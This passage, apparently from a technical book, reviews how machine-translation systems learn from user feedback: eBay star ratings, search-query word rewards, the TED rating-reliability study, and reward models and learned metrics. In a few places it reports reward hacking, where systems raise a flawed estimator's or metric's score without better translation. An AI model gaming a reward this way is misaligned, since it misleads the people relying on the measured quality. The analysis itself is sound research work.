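
The researchers wanted to improve a neural network trained on 2.7 million English-Spanish sentence pairs from sources such as parliamentary debates and film subtitles. The training data included no product titles. The translations in the log came from a different system, the one eBay used in production.

They first used deterministic propensity matching with reweighting, the objective from the statistical translation experiments. Since reweighting over the whole log is impractical for a neural network, they reweighted within batches of 30 titles. They also replaced each title's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because whole-title probabilities are extremely small. Finally, they subtracted the average reward so far from each reward.

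If the average reward is 0.8, a five-star title counts as +0.2 and a one-star title as −0.8. Before reweighting, training therefore pushes the one-star translation down four times as hard as it pushes the five-star translation up. The strongest pushes came from the low ratings, which the annotators tended to reject.

For comparison, the researchers ran a simulation with 62,162 other product titles that had reference translations. The system translated these titles itself, and the reward for each translation was its sentence-level BLEU. The table shows the results on 1,000 test titles. The last column shows results for the doubly controlled objective, which adds a reward estimator.

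| Source of rewards | Before training | Propensity matching | Propensity matching, rewards shuffled | Doubly controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (BLEU) | 28.38 | 30.19 | 28.20 | 31.11 |
| Customers' stars | 28.38 | 28.19 | 28.19 | 28.41 |

In the simulation, the system gained 1.81 BLEU from the correct rewards and nothing from shuffled ones, so the method can learn from a good signal. Shuffling the star ratings among titles made no difference. Training used the same batch size and step size in both cases. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that learning from the logged stars amounts to learning from noise.

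The comparison is good evidence that the stars were a problem, but it does not prove that they were the only one, because the two experiments differed in more than the rewards. The simulated log contained the system's own translations instead of another system's, as in the real log. The simulated reward was also the measure used in the final test. A cleaner experiment would have kept eBay's logged translations and replaced only the stars, for example with scores from professional translators.

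Propensity matching was not reliable even with clean rewards. Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the French-English news experiment from the statistical study with a neural system, and its score went from 27.55 to 27.54 BLEU. The statistical system had gained about 1 BLEU on the same data. The doubly controlled objective raised the neural system's score to 28.20.

Kreutzer and colleagues later cited the eBay log as an example of noise so strong that it may prevent learning completely. But random noise alone doesn't seem to fully explain the failure, because the Maryland systems learned from ratings with as much random variation as those of real crowd workers. With those ratings, the better translation still got the higher score most of the time. Judging by the audit, this happened with eBay's star ratings only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

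### A reward estimator that accepted empty translations

For the doubly controlled objective, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the reward from the English title and its Spanish translation. On unseen titles, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the simulated rewards but only 0.12 with the customers' stars. One reason is that the training method favours predictions near the average, which are not very informative when most ratings are at the top of the scale.

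Kreutzer tested this estimator by damaging translations. It gave the undamaged translations an average of 53.93 on a scale from 0 to 100. Shuffling the words lowered the predicted reward by only 0.6, while BLEU fell to 4.87. Leaving the title in English raised the predicted reward slightly. When Kreutzer deleted the translations, the estimator still predicted 28.89.

Training a system to score well on this estimator does little to encourage good translation. The doubly controlled objective raised the predicted reward by 1.49 points, but BLEU stayed about the same and translation error rate rose from 57.58 to 64.25. Translation error rate counts how many words one would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn the output into the reference, per 100 reference words, so higher is worse. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what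 the reward was meant to measure.

### Copying the production system

A simpler method, bandit-to-supervised conversion, worked much better. Developers treat logged outputs as if they were correct answers and train on them in the ordinary way, using the feedback, if at all, only to choose which outputs to keep. For eBay, this meant keeping the titles with five stars and training the new system to reproduce their logged translations.

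The researchers used two versions of this training. The first was ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of every word in the logged translation. The second added minimum risk training, in which the system draws five translations $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ of each title and learns to prefer those that resemble the logged one. For a title $\mathbf{x}$ with the sampled translations $S(\mathbf{x})$, it maximises

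$$\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\in S(\mathbf{x})} \tilde\pi(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\mid\mathbf{x})\,\delta(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}), \qquad \tilde\pi(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\mid\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\mathbf{y}'\in S(\mathbf{x})}\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}'\mid\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}}$$

where $\delta(\tilde{\mathbf{y}})$ is the sentence-level BLEU of the sampled translation, with the logged translation as the reference, and $\alpha$ controls how evenly the probability is spread over the samples. This is no longer bandit learning, because the system can score as many translations of a title as it likes.

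| Training data | Titles | Ordinary training | With minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 0 | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| All star-rated titles | 69,412 | 31.98 | 34.47 |
| Titles with five stars | 40,064 | – | 34.35 |
| Random selection of star-rated titles | 40,064 | – | 34.16 |
| Other titles with human translations | 62,162 | 31.72 | 34.79 |

The new system gained about 6 BLEU from training on the five-star titles. A random selection of the same size did almost as well, although only 55% of its titles had five stars, and using all the titles did slightly better. The differences between these three systems were not significant, so the stars had contributed nothing measurable. The gain came from imitating the production system's translations of product titles.

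Training on those translations helped about as much as training on a similar number of titles translated by people, as the last row shows. The production system could presumably already handle the language of product listings, whereas the new system had been trained on debates and subtitles. Training the new system to reproduce the logged translations gave it that ability.

Propensity matching did not get this benefit from the same log, probably because it learns from differences between rewards. After the average reward is subtracted, training on shuffled rewards lowers the probability of a logged translation about as often as it raises it, whereas ordinary training ignores the rewards and makes every logged translation more probable.

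An operator who wants to improve the system that produced the log would probably gain much less from copying its logged translations, since that system already produces them. Kreutzer and colleagues did not report the production system's BLEU score on the test titles, so the published results do not show whether any of the new systems translated better than the one eBay already had.

### Rewarding the customer's own words

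The second log came from eBay's search engine. When a customer typed a Spanish query, eBay translated it into English, searched the English listings, translated the titles it found into Spanish and displayed them. If the customer clicked a title, eBay stored the query and the title, each in both languages.

The researchers discarded records in which the query was the same in both languages. They also discarded records in which more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title, since this suggested a translation or search error. They kept 164,065 records, 15% of the original collection.

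One customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle padlock) and clicked on a listing whose English title contained "lock" several times. The production system had translated the word as "bloqueo" (blocking) and "cerradura" (a door lock). The Spanish title did not contain "candado", so the query included a word that the translation probably should have used.

To turn this into a number, Kreutzer and colleagues defined query recall as the share of the query's words that occur in the translated title. Here it is 0.5, because "bicicleta" occurs and "candado" does not. (Their printed formula divides by the length of the title instead, which the thesis corrects.)

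They first filtered by query recall, training the model only on the 61,965 translations that contained every word of the query. This gave 34.17 BLEU, compared with 34.13 for a random selection of the same size and 34.39 for all the clicked titles. As with the star ratings, filtering made no noticeable difference.

What did make a difference was giving each word its own reward. For a word $w$ and a query $\mathbf{q}$,

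$$\text{match}(w,\mathbf{q}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w \text{ occurs in } \mathbf{q}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the new objective replaces the score for the whole translation with these word rewards:

$$\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\in S(\mathbf{x})}\ \prod_{t=1}^{m}\tilde\pi(\tilde y_t\mid\mathbf{x},\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_{t-1})\ \text{match}(\tilde y_t,\mathbf{q})$$

where $m$ is the length of the sampled translation. Taken literally, this product is zero as soon as a translation contains a single word that is not in the query, which is true of nearly every title. The accompanying explanation, that words receive individual weights, fits better with an update in which each word's reward multiplies only that word's gradient:

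$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}\text{match}(\tilde y_t,\mathbf{q})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid\mathbf{x},\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the query is "candado bicicleta" and the system samples "cerradura de bicicleta". With a single reward of 0.5 for the whole phrase, training reinforces "cerradura" as much as "bicicleta". With a separate reward for each word, it reinforces only "bicicleta". If another sample contains "candado", it reinforces that word too.

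A system trained on word rewards alone would learn to output only query words. The researchers combined this objective with ordinary training on the logged translations to preserve the rest of the title. They also relaxed the matching rule to allow for spelling mistakes and different word endings. The best system in the next table needed this relaxed rule to handle queries typed by ordinary customers.

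| System | Query recall (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 45.96 | 28.38 |
| Trained on human translations | 51.89 | 34.79 |
| Trained on all star-rated titles | 62.92 | 34.47 |
| Trained on all clicked titles | 63.21 | 34.39 |
| eBay's production system | 65.33 | – |
| Trained on clicked titles with word rewards | 68.12 | 34.52 |

Kreutzer and colleagues say in their text that query recall improved by 12 percentage points over the starting system, but the figures in their table differ by 22. Copying the clicked titles accounts for about 17 of the 22 points, and the word rewards account for the other 5. According to the thesis, the advantage in BLEU over the other systems trained on logs was not significant. So the query reward mainly changed which words the system chose, without lowering its BLEU score.

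This system was also the only one to exceed the production system's query recall, which copying alone had not done. It had an advantage because it had been trained for that measure. But query recall does measure something that BLEU does not. The system trained on human translations had the highest BLEU score in the table and one of the lowest recalls, because professional translators do not necessarily use the words that customers search for.

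In one published example, the starting system translated the "attachment" of a power drill as "adjuntos", a word for email attachments. Training on all the clicked titles did not correct this, but training with word rewards produced "accesorio", the word in one of the reference translations. In another, the production system had used "pinceles" and "cepillo" for a set of make-up brushes, while customers searched for "brochas", the word that the system trained with word rewards used.

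### Why the query is worth more than the click

A click alone would have been a poor reward. Every title in this log had been clicked, so each would have received the same reward, and training would have amounted to copying the log. The researchers did this when they trained on all the clicked titles. The 5 points of recall gained over that baseline therefore roughly measure what the query added to the click.

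Even a log that included unclicked titles would show only whether each title was clicked, which might depend on the price or the picture. The search query contains specific words in the customer's own language. Customers type it before they see the translated titles, so neither the picture nor the quality of the translation can influence it. The click is still useful because it suggests that the customer's words apply to this product.

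The query also avoids the main limitation of bandit feedback. Like a very short piece of a reference translation, it can be compared with any translation of the title, including ones that no system has shown. Kreutzer and colleagues could therefore draw five new translations for each title and reward all of them without training a model to predict what customers would think.

A search query covers only part of a translated title, however, and the words outside it earn no reward whether they are right or wrong. The system that learned to write "brochas" also translated the "foundation" in "foundation brush" as "fundación" (a charitable foundation), where the production system had correctly written "base". For a set of plastic shoe boxes for men and women, the new system learned the useful word "para" (for) from a query, but it left out the mention of women and described the shoes, not the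 boxes, as plastic. Word rewards do not depend on how the words relate to one another, so "plastic boxes for shoes" and "boxes for plastic shoes" earn the same reward.

Under this reward, a correct synonym also counts as a failure if the customer used a different word. The relaxed matching rule is too lenient because it accepts any two words that differ by fewer than three letters, so "sin" (without) counts as a match for "con" (with). A title offering a lamp without a cable could therefore earn the full reward for a query about a lamp with one.

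The log contains only products that customers found and clicked, so it has no record of translations so misleading that everybody ignored the listing. The production system's recall of 65.33% may overstate its quality for the same reason, since customers probably prefer to click on titles that contain the words they searched for. Kreutzer and colleagues did not report whether buyers or professional translators preferred the new titles. They planned to update eBay's system regularly with batches of customer behaviour.

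### Later uses in online shops

Other online retailers have since published similar work, mostly on translating queries rather than titles. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Neural Query Translation into Cross Lingual Information Retrieval*, used clicks on AliExpress, a shopping site owned by Alibaba. For each Russian query and its English translation, they calculated the share of users who clicked on at least one product in the results. They then added the translations with high click rates to the training data, another example of bandit-to-supervised conversion.

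Yao and colleagues considered clicks unreliable for rare queries and required at least 15 users per query. This excluded most queries, since more than 80% had fewer than five users. If half of all users click on average, the click rate among 15 users has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. They compared translations with click rates above 70% to those with rates below 30%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

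They tested both groups with a system trained on news and a stronger one trained on shopping data. The table also shows how many of the first ten search results were relevant.

| Added training data | News system: BLEU | News system: relevant results | Shopping system: BLEU | Shopping system: relevant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.23 | 42.7% | 32.40 | 59.7% |
| Translations with few clicks | 32.57 | 53.7% | 33.78 | 59.7% |
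| Translations with many clicks | 34.15 | 60.3% | 34.78 | 66.3% |

For the news system, translations that had attracted few clicks produced more than three quarters of the gain in BLEU. This fits the eBay finding that most of the benefit comes from training on the right kind of text. Unlike at eBay, though, the feedback also made a difference. The shopping system had already been trained on this kind of text, and only translations with many clicks improved its search results.

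Search queries may have worked better because their feedback was averaged over many users, while most of eBay's titles had only one rating. But the two groups contained different queries rather than good and bad translations of the same queries. Queries with many clicks may be clearer, or may be for products that the shop has in stock. Yao and colleagues suggest that the ranking of the products, not the translation, caused some of the low click rates.

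A related method takes words from the products that users click. In *Constraint Translation Candidates* (2020), Bi, Yao and other AliExpress researchers listed the ten most promising English translations of each Russian word, judging by the text of products that people had clicked after searching for that word. They then steered the translation system towards these candidates, which kept it from translating the phone brand Meizu as "maize", for example. The overall improvement was small, from 43.93 to 44.20 BLEU, and the share of relevant products found rose from 86.69% to 87.02%.

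Two Amazon papers also use search behaviour to improve translation. *Improve MT for Search with selected Translation Memory using Search Signals* (Zhang, 2022) selects stored translations that lead to better search results. *Improve Machine Translation in E-commerce Multilingual Search with Contextual Signal* (Zhang, Nakatani and colleagues) derives bilingual training data from the series of queries a customer types in one session.

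Outside shopping, companies have asked users for corrections, which contain more information than stars but require more effort. *Leveraging Online User Feedback to Improve SMT* describes an attempt to learn from the edits of non-professional users of a commercial translation website. The edits were so uneven that the researchers trained classifiers to pick out the useful ones. The translation company RWS advertises a system on its *Feedback Editor* product page that makes users' corrections immediately available to all other users. In *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov at eBay simulated users who highlight a correct part of a translation.

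Less has been published about star ratings. Facebook also collected them for its translations, but Kreutzer wrote in 2020 that it was not clear whether eBay or Facebook used them to improve its system. By then, eBay had removed the stars from its product pages.

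## Eight hundred TED translations: which ratings people give consistently and models can learn

The eBay researchers received only average star ratings, so they could not tell careful customers from careless ones. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected ratings under controlled conditions. They studied the reliability of these ratings, meaning how far raters agree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. They also studied learnability, meaning how well a reward estimator trained on the ratings predicts the quality of new translations.

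They compared two ways of asking for feedback. A rater can score a single translation from one to five, or choose the better of two. Since the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s, researchers have often assumed that people find comparisons easier. If comparisons were much more reliable, an operator might ask users for them even though users would have to read more.

### The two rating tasks

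Two neural systems translated German sentences from TED talks into English. One had been trained on general texts, and the other had been trained further on talks. The researchers chose 400 sentences whose two translations were similar in length but differed greatly in how much they overlapped with the reference. The two translations therefore usually differed in quality, which should have made them fairly easy to compare.

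Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from "very bad" to "very good". Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or stated no preference. All were fluent in both languages. Like real users, they saw no reference translation, and their instructions did not define what made a translation good.

To measure how consistent the students were, the researchers showed 200 of the translations, or 100 of the pairs, a second time. They divided each task into five parts and never repeated an item within a part.

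### Krippendorff's alpha

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among ratings of the same item with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings on a numerical scale, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

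Alpha squares the differences between ratings, so a disagreement between one star and five counts sixteen times as much as one between four and five. The figures below are therefore not comparable with the Fleiss' kappa of 0.12 from the eBay audit. James (2026) adds in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, that alpha also works when some raters skip some items, as product users inevitably do.

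In the following example, a generous and a harsh rater score four translations. The last two columns contain standardised ratings, which are explained below.

| Translation | Generous rater | Harsh rater | Generous rater, standardised | Harsh rater, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |

The squared differences between the original ratings are 4, 4, 1 and 9, so their average, $D_o$, is 4.5. The eight ratings form 28 pairs with an average squared difference of 3.43, which gives an alpha of 1 − 4.5/3.43 = −0.31. The value is negative because two ratings of the same translation differ more, on average, than two ratings picked at random. Yet the raters partly agree, since both consider the first translation the worst.

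Standardisation reveals this agreement by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings and dividing the result by their standard deviation. The raters' averages here are 4 and 2, and both standard deviations are 0.71. After standardisation, $D_o$ is 1 and $D_e$ is 2.29, so alpha rises to 0.56. Dividing by the standard deviation matters when one rater uses the whole scale and another uses only the middle of it.

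This correction assumes that all raters saw translations of similar quality. The students did, because they rated the same set. In a product log, a user with a low average may be harsh or may have received bad translations, and a user who has rated only once has no standard deviation.

### How far the students agreed

| | Five-point ratings | Five-point ratings, standardised | Choices between pairs |
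|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.2308 | 0.2820 | 0.2385 |
| Average agreement with oneself | 0.4014 | 0.4014 | 0.5085 |
| Agreement between raters, inconsistent raters dropped | – | 0.5059 | 0.3912 |
| Agreement between raters, disputed items dropped | – | 0.3236 | 0.3519 |

Before any adjustment, agreement between raters was almost the same for the five-point ratings and the pairwise choices. Standardising the five-point ratings improved agreement significantly, which suggests that some students were harsher than others. However, the standardised ratings were not significantly more reliable than the pairwise choices.

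The students agreed with themselves more than with one another. Their self-agreement was higher for pairs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16), and with so few raters the test could easily have missed a real difference of this size. Standardisation does not affect self-agreement, because it shifts and stretches all of one person's ratings in the same way.

A rater can be very consistent and still judge translations badly, for example by always rewarding fluent English without checking it against the German. Disagreement between raters may reflect different priorities as well as carelessness.

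In the published examples, the students agreed closely when rating translations with obvious blunders. They disagreed about "Find out how you would survive", a fluent English sentence that left out the second of two German sentences. In the other task, everyone preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities", but they were split almost evenly between "offered the people something" and "offered people anything" in a sentence about pension plans with between two and 59 funds.

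Afterwards, the students rated the pairwise task slightly easier than the five-point task, at 5.69 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 means very easy. Those who gave five-point ratings found it hard to weigh different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared pairs had trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

### What the filtered figures can show

Some students were much more consistent than others, so Kreutzer and colleagues tried dropping the least consistent. In the five-point task, requiring a self-agreement of at least 0.49 left 8 of the 16 students, whose agreement with one another was 0.5059. In the pairwise task, requiring at least 0.66 left 5 of the 14, whose agreement with one another was 0.3912.

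These two figures are too weak to show that five-point ratings are more reliable than comparisons. The researchers used a different cut-off for each task, standardised only the five-point ratings, and ended up with just 8 people for one task and 5 for the other. Kreutzer and colleagues nevertheless cite the figures as evidence for five-point ratings in their 2020 overview, and say that the common belief that comparisons are more reliable proved false for translation.

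Which kind of rating is more reliable also depends on the filter. When the researchers dropped the most disputed items but kept at least 70% of all items, agreement was higher for the pairs, at 0.3519 against 0.3236. The overview attributes the 0.39 to this kind of filtering, but in the original study it comes from dropping raters. Dropping disputed items is a questionable way to improve reliability, because it necessarily raises agreement and removes the difficult cases. Selecting raters by self-agreement is fairer because it ignores whether they agree with others.

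In the study, five-point ratings were about as reliable as comparisons, so operators can ask users to rate one output at a time without an obvious loss of reliability. Operators who know which user gave each rating can also improve the ratings by standardising them for each user and selecting consistent raters.

### Averages are more reliable than single ratings

The reward estimators did not learn from individual ratings but from averages over all the students. A standard formula gives the approximate reliability of an average over $k$ raters, assuming that their errors are independent:

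$$\alpha_k = \frac{k\,\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\,\alpha}$$

| | Raters | Agreement between raters | Estimated reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings, standardised | 16 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Same, consistent raters only | 8 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Choices between pairs | 14 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Same, consistent raters only | 5 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

By this estimate, dropping half the students hardly improved the reliability of the five-point averages. It made the averages for the pairs less reliable, because the loss of nine raters outweighed the improvement in agreement.

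These data contain far more ratings per output than a typical log. The study covers only 800 translations but has about 16,000 five-point judgements, if every student completed the task. At eBay, two thirds of the titles had a single rating. An operator with one rating per output would have a reliability of about 0.28, even if its users were as careful as these students.

### Two reward estimators

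The researchers trained a neural network to read a German sentence and its translation and predict a reward. For the five-point ratings, they averaged the students' standardised ratings, rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and minimised the average squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_i - \hat\delta(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_i)\big)^2$$

For the pairs, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two predicted rewards into the probability that people prefer one translation to the other:

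$$P(\mathbf{y}^1 \succ \mathbf{y}^2) = \frac{e^{\hat\delta(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}^1)}}{e^{\hat\delta(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}^1)} + e^{\hat\delta(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}^2)}}$$

Training brings this probability close to the share of students who preferred $\mathbf{y}^1$. If 10 students prefer the first translation and 4 the second, the share is 0.71, and the predicted rewards should differ by log(10/4) = 0.92. Rewards of 0.92 and 0 fit this result, and so do 5.92 and 5. The choices therefore don't show whether both translations are good or both are bad.

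To test how well models can learn from the ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues had the estimators score 1,314 new translations and compared the scores with translation error rate. A good estimator gives lower scores to translations with more errors, so the rank correlation between its scores and the error rate should be strongly negative.

| Source of the training rewards | Squared error | Bradley-Terry |
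|---|---|---|
| Simulated from BLEU | −0.2571 | −0.1307 |
| Students | −0.2193 | −0.1310 |
| Consistent students only | −0.2341 | −0.1255 |

All the correlations are weak. Squared-error training clearly did better than Bradley-Terry training, and the researchers concluded that five-point ratings are more useful for estimating quality. Filtering made little difference. With 1,314 translations, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so the small changes in the last row may be due to chance.

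The gap between the two methods was even larger with simulated rewards (first row of the table), which involve no human inconsistency. This counts against the link the researchers draw between the better estimator and the more reliable ratings. The design of the test may explain part of the gap, because it ranks translations of different sentences against one another, whereas Bradley-Terry training compares only translations of the same sentence. The pairwise estimator also learned from 400 comparisons instead of 800 scores.

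The students' judgements also made up only a small part of the training data. To keep the estimators from memorising them, the researchers added 90,000 simulated examples. They had the general system produce nine translations for each of 10,000 sentences from its own training data, and scored them with sentence-level BLEU. Four out of five training batches came from these examples.

An operator could do the same, since it would already have reference translations for its general training data. But the study does not include an estimator trained on the simulated examples alone, so it is unclear why the students' ratings worked almost as well as clean BLEU scores for the same translations. The ratings may have been good, or the estimator may have learned mostly from the 90,000 other examples.

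### From ratings to better translations

Finally, the researchers used the feedback to adapt the general system to TED talks. To train it directly on the 800 logged translations, they used the reweighted off-policy objective from the statistical translation experiments. When they used a reward estimator instead, it scored five translations of each sentence drawn from the system. They kept the draws close to the system's preferred translation because the estimator might misjudge unusual ones.

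| Training | BLEU with simulated rewards | BLEU with students' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Directly on the logged ratings | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Through the Bradley-Terry estimator | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Through the squared-error estimator | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Through the squared-error estimator, consistent students only | – | 28.1 |
| On unlimited simulated rewards | 32.5 | – |

All the gains were statistically significant. The squared-error estimator more than doubled the gain from direct training, but its gain was still only a fifth of that from unlimited simulated rewards. Training on reference translations of the talks would have added about 7 BLEU.

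The students' feedback was as useful as simulated feedback on the same translations, so the small number of translations was a bigger problem than inconsistent raters. Direct training overfitted to them, and even perfect scores did not help.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the students' ratings. Half of the logged translations came from the system already adapted to talks, so direct training may have helped partly by copying that system, as happened at eBay. The gain from training with the estimators may have come more from the 90,000 BLEU scores than from the ratings. Shuffling the students' ratings and repeating the training would have tested both possibilities. The paper presents its results as proof that reinforcement learning works with small amounts of fairly reliable human feedback. The results are stronger evidence that an estimator can improve a translation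 system even if its predictions correlate only weakly with quality.

### Later studies of how people judge

More recent studies have also found low agreement, even among professionals. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) avoided a weakness of the TED study by having the same three translators judge each translation in every format. They also converted all the judgements into preferences between two translations before calculating alpha, so the figures are directly comparable.

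| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.2178 | 0.2345 |
| Choosing between two translations | 0.2380 | 0.2402 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.2510 | 0.3594 |

Choosing between two translations without marking errors increased agreement very little, but it cost about a third less than the usual method of marking errors in one translation at a time. Agreement was highest when raters marked errors with both translations in view, which makes them less likely to notice a mistake in one and overlook it in the other. This takes more work than most users would accept.

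The pattern is similar for chatbots. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked online workers to rate two answers on a slider and then say which they preferred. For written answers, alpha was 0.228 for the slider ratings and 0.217 for the preferences. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.157 to 0.298 and 0.167 to 0.268, largely overlap. Averaging about nine raters raised reliability from 0.24 for one rater to 0.74.

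People also change their minds about chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. This rate was 73.9% when they had originally found one answer much better and 58.6% when they had found it only slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences, which give a clearer signal but leave out the small differences that matter when two systems are almost equally good.

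*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that two experts comparing the same research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and calls this a practical upper bound for a model trained on their choices. James cites researchers who warn against treating human agreement as a limit. A model that has to predict the majority choice of several experts can be right more often than two of them agree, because a majority is more reliable than one person.

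### Ratings and comparisons for training language models

Developers of chat assistants, who mostly train on comparisons, often keep ratings only as additional information, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Even when annotators state how strongly they prefer an answer, developers often use only which answer they preferred. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a framework that also uses the strength of the preference.

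The evidence for this habit is mixed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and comparisons for the same chatbot answers and trained a reward model on each. They tested how often the models gave the better of two answers the higher reward:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, strong preferences weighted more | 92.7 |
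| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Squared error, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the combined model brought its score to 94.1. The format mattered less than whether training accounted for the strength of preferences, and the two kinds of data complemented each other. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time.

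Wang and colleagues also filtered their data heavily, keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping pairs on which even those differed widely. This raised a measure of agreement from 0.489 to 0.843. As with the disputed TED translations, much of the increase comes from the selection itself, so it is weak evidence of how well ordinary users would agree.

For translation, Tan and Monz (2025) got the opposite result from the TED study. They trained their metric, *ReMedy*, from the same pretrained language model as COMET-22, a translation metric trained with squared error, but used a Bradley-Terry objective. *ReMedy* agreed with people on which of two systems was better in 85.8% of cases, compared with 82.8% for the squared-error version. For individual passages, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%.

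However, Tan and Monz built the pairs from ratings that people had given to individual translations of the same sentence, not from direct comparisons. An operator can therefore collect ratings of single outputs and still train on comparisons, but only if the log has ratings for several outputs per input.

Bradley-Terry training uses only the differences between rewards, so the predicted rewards drifted upwards to an average of 17. A penalty on rewards outside the range from −3 to 3 stopped this and improved average accuracy by 7 points. The TED researchers did not report using such a penalty and had far fewer human judgements, which may partly explain their weaker Bradley-Terry results.

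Tan and Monz also mention earlier work which found that standardisation makes squared-error metrics better at scoring individual passages but can make them worse at ranking whole systems. A likely reason is that the raters did not all see translations of similar quality.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a more fundamental objection to comparisons. They prove that no method can always find the best model from comparisons, however many it has. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another improves the style of two harmless answers. A count of preferred answers favours the second model by two to one. As with the two worlds in the "Sie" and "du" example, identical data can come from different situations. Two people can agree on the better answer to every prompt but prefer different models because they care about different prompts.

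They therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took only 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing the better answer. On unseen pairs, a model trained on the amounts chose the preferred answer about as often as one trained on simple choices (51.6% against 51.1%). Weighting each pair by its amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on the amounts did worse on questions of style.

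A five-point scale records some of this information, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that five stars do not mean five times as good as one. The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay.

Comparisons have another weakness when language models replace human raters. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), models that compared two answers were more easily swayed by an assertive tone, length or flattery than models that scored each answer separately. This does not show that people react the same way.

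### Learned metrics as rewards in translation

Metrics such as COMET and MetricX are much larger successors to the TED study's reward estimator, and they learn from the ratings collected in annual translation competitions. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) explains that a simple check for the right answer, which works in mathematics, fails in translation because a sentence has many good translations. Its reward therefore combines translation metrics with a check of the output's format.

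Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a system trained on several rewards at once. One comes from a version of MetricX that predicts a translation's error score, from 0 to 25, without a reference translation. Another measures overlap with a synthetic reference, and a third comes from a language model that penalises phrases a native speaker would not use.

These metrics are far more accurate than the estimator trained on 800 translations, but they still miss some errors. Tan and Monz tested several of them on deliberately flawed translations, including correct translations into the wrong language. COMET-22 and a MetricX model scored the wrong-language translation higher in about two thirds of cases, presumably because its meaning was right. The eBay estimator similarly gave slightly higher rewards to titles left in English.

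A system trained on such a metric can exploit the flaw. *Mending the Holes* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of reward hacking in a multilingual system that learns from untranslated sentences. The system produces several translations of each sentence, and the reward combines a quality metric with checks that the output is in the requested language and that its words correspond to those of the original.

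Better metrics can also produce better systems. When Tan and Monz replaced one metric with theirs to select the preferred translations for training a language model, BLEU rose from 28.6 to 29.8 on one test set and from 28.0 to 29.4 on another. They did not use BLEU in the selection, so the gains were not just a result of training the system to score well on the selection metric.

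## Feedback on parts of an output: a map-question parser and marked translation errors

Star ratings and comparisons both judge a translation as a whole, so they do not show which word a user objected to. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem: they have to work out which parts of an output earned the praise or the blame. A single reward $\delta$ gives every token the same push:

$$\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j}\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_j\mid\mathbf{x},\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_{j-1})$$

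Training can still succeed with many records, because a word that is usually wrong tends to appear in outputs with low rewards, but longer outputs need more records. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models. One model it cites writes about 23,000 tokens on average to solve a competition mathematics problem and receives a reward only at the end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats credit assignment as unsolved.

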